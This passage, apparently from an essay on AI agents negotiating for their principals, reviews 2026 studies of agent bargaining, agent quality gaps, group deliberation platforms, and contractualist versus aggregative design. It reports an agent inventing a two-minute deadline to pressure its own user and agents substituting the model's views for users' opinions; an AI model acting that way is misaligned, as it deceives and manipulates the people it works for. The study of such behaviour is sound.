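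Agents often have to negotiate with each other, and in recent tests they could usually reach a deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings for 69 employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between a buyer and a seller. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before subtracting losses from delay. They took about three rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and if delay reduces the value of a deal, this wasted 21–34% of the possible gains.

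The quality of a principal's agent also affects what that principal gets. In a parallel test, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less; the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. In Liang and Xu's study, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable never did.

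*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also argues that personal agents could give people more power against online platforms. But a personal agent isn't always loyal to its user. In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent invented a two-minute deadline to push its own user to accept a deal.

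Personal agents can also take part in a joint decision. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where each user's agent writes an opinion and ranks possible group statements. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The agents seem to have partly replaced their users' views with the model's own, which would make agreement look easier than it is. Giving each user an agent also hasn't removed the need to aggregate preferences, since the platform combines the agents' rankings with the Schulze method to pick a winner.

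A defender of aggregation can add that a shared agent could carry out any deal that separate agents reach, without the delay or the unequal bargaining skill. This is true if both principals are as honest with the shared agent about what they want as they would be with their own agents. Ana may reasonably refuse to be that honest if she thinks Ben could get the information from the shared agent.

### Where the disagreement remains

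Contractualists can accept Pareto optimality. If Ana and Ben both prefer Q to S and nobody else is affected, neither could reasonably object to Q. Contractualists and defenders of aggregation disagree about how to choose among policies that aren't dominated, and above all about whether many small gains can outweigh one person's large loss, which more data about preferences won't resolve.

The two sides also disagree about what an agent should do when its principals have accepted a norm that leaves them both worse off. Ana and Ben's agreement to take turns is one such norm, since both would do better with Q every day. An aggregator would have the assistant choose Q anyway, while a contractualist would have it tell them about Q and keep taking turns until they change the agreement. When the principals are easy to reach, the assistant can easily ask them, and both approaches will probably lead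 to Q. When they aren't, as with Chloe and her email, the designer has to decide how far an agent may act on an agreement its principals haven't made.
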